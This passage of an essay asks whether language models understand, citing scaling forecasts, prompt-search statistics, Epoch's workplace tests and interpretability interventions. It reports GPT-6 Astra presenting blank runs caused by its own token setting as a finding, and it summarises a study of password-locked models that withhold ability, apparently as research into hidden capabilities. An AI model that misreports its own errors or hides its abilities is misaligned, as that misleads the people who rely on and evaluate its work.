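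They did not deny that the large models could add. Their explanation also doesn't make the ability easy to forecast, because a forecaster still has to know how accuracy per token will improve on that task. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tests, models do no better than guessing until their average penalty falls below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published attempts to extrapolate test scores from small models to large ones, and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

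In July 2026, Keller and Eisenmann still considered it a puzzle that researchers fail to predict many abilities from the training goal, the data and the architecture. Training on correct answers has made the old curves less useful, because it can improve a model's mathematics without making it better at predicting web pages.

### Explaining away failures

When a model fails, someone who believes it understands can say that a larger model will succeed, that the question was badly worded, or that the model has the ability but did not show it. Each reply has sometimes been right. Larger models stopped making most of the errors that Marcus collected, and GPT-3 recognised nonsense questions once its prompt included a warning about them. Gwern Branwen, who had managed to get advice about bears from GPT-3, made the general point in 2020 that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not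 the absence".

This is logically correct, but a believer who offers no further test has made the claim that the model has the ability impossible to refute. "It must have been in the data" can do the same for the claim that it lacks the ability. Searching for a good prompt can also turn up a right answer by luck. If a model guesses at a yes-or-no question and is given ten differently worded prompts, the probability of at least one right answer is 99.9%. The remedy is to choose the prompt first and then use it on new questions. A model that guesses will get 18 or more out of 20 right only about once in 5,000 tries.

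To test the idea of unrevealed ability, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models in 2024 to perform well only if the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. Someone who claims that a model has a hidden ability can therefore usually be asked to bring it out with a little training, and should be less confident if that fails.

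Tests of whether models can work out what people believe show that some excuses for a model's failure are better than others. In 2023, Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a standard story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model correctly answered that someone who reads the label will expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model often gave the same answer. Keller and Eisenmann report two later responses. Pi and colleagues (2025) proposed that the model can represent beliefs but does not realise that people can see through transparent bags. If so, it should do better when the story spells this out, and many of the errors did disappear. The added sentence also gives away part of the answer, so the support is modest. Meulen and colleagues (2025) concluded that a language model may simply express this ability differently from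 people, but almost any score would fit that conclusion unless they specify the difference.

### Harper, Piper and the motivated human

Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". The "will not" sounds like a forecast, but Harper did not name a task that a model without understanding would fail. In a column on the article for The Argument, Kelsey Piper calls this kind of writing "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely false as worded but mislead well-informed readers.

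Piper's reply includes a weak argument. Piper asks how a program that only produced likely words could write deliberately surprising text on request, as Claude can. But after such a request, surprising text is the likely continuation.

Piper writes in the column that, for almost all tasks on a computer, people will predict Claude best by imagining "a very smart, very motivated human". This advice is more useful than either "it's autocomplete" or "it understands" because it leads to definite predictions that can turn out wrong. When Piper asked Claude for an old base model to quote in the column, Claude chose one and had it running on Piper's laptop within five minutes, as someone following the advice would have expected.

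Piper concedes that the models write worse than some journalists, but adds that a smart friend who seldom writes would also produce a poor opinion piece. If a believer can choose the imagined person after seeing a model's weakness, the advice will fit any result. In a comment on the column, one reader objected that Claude could not really operate software through windows and buttons, and asked who would trust it with a credit card to book a trip.

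Later models supply better evidence for Piper's view than the column did. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the keyboard's two control programs, worked out how to use the keys and the knob, and wrote six games. But when he asked for a website about a literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it produced a joyless series of pages and tests, and then a childish game with bells. It fixed each fault within minutes of his complaint but identified none of them unprompted. Mollick was not always sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

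The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two leading models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. A clever newcomer might also fall short, so the figure alone is weak evidence against Piper. A mistake by GPT-6 Astra is stronger evidence. The model ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A smart, motivated person who saw that many blanks would probably have checked the settings.

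*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general ability. Someone who pictured both models as the same capable person would not have expected that gap. The tests are not a fair sample of office work. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and removing tasks that models can already do makes them look worse than they are.

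Pictures are a clearer problem for Piper's advice. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, describes a test of what a scene implies but does not show, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People scored 93.1%, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and results, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Someone who imagined a capable person and gave GPT-6 Astra a 93% chance of success on every question would have a Brier score of about 0.40, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% every time.

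Two other studies are harder to draw a verdict from. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye report that when models searched for a new training technique, they achieved at most 15% of the improvement given by a technique that people had recently published. Most very smart people would probably not have matched the published technique either. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) used ratings by 6,749 scientists of research ideas that models had generated from those scientists' own papers. No model proposed, unprompted, that an effect does not exist, which people do more freely. Nobody would have expected that from imagining a motivated human in the model's place.

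The advice goes wrong because it assumes that abilities go together in models as they do in people. If a person can settle an open problem in mathematics, that is excellent evidence that they can also see whether a shelf is full, but the same isn't true of a model. Piper's image is still a better starting point than "autocomplete" for predicting how a model will do on a well-defined programming task. But "better than anything else" is too strong, since looking up how the same model did on similar tasks will usually give a more accurate prediction.

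### Altering the mechanism

Researchers can make a more definite claim about a model if they identify a part of its internal workings and predict how altering that part will change the output. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. They trained a small transformer to predict the next move from lists of squares such as "E3, D3", without telling it that there was a board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, only about 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. When they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the model still made almost no illegal moves in such games, so it had not just memorised them.

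Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal numbers. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. A probe might find information that the network never uses, so they also changed the numbers until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. If the network was using this internal board, it should now predict the legal moves on the altered board. It did, with an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach, where remembering past games would not help.

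The same kind of experiment works on commercial models. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers at Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge component in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz regard such components as a basic form of conceptual understanding. A reader who dislikes the word "understanding" can still accept the experiment, because the prediction does not depend on it.

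The rhyme-planning experiment mentioned earlier comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Before it wrote that line, the candidate rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote one ending in "green". In a test on 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time. The team had expected to show that the model did not plan ahead.

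These results are strong evidence against the strong claim that language models are gigantic n-gram models, but they do not show that every network contains an accurate picture of its subject. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. The models nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by their answers contained impossible roads, and their accuracy fell sharply when the researchers forced detours. Although a network can track an Othello board well, researchers have to test each network to learn how accurately it represents its own subject.

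The methods also have limited reach. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only part of the computation. Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that by December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team is having more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text.

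Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap switched off single neurons, the smallest units of a network, or moved their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented related concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. Researchers would still have to trace how the neurons combine. Nobody has yet used an account of a model's neurons to predict, before running the model, that GPT-6 Astra would mistake its own token limit for a discovery.
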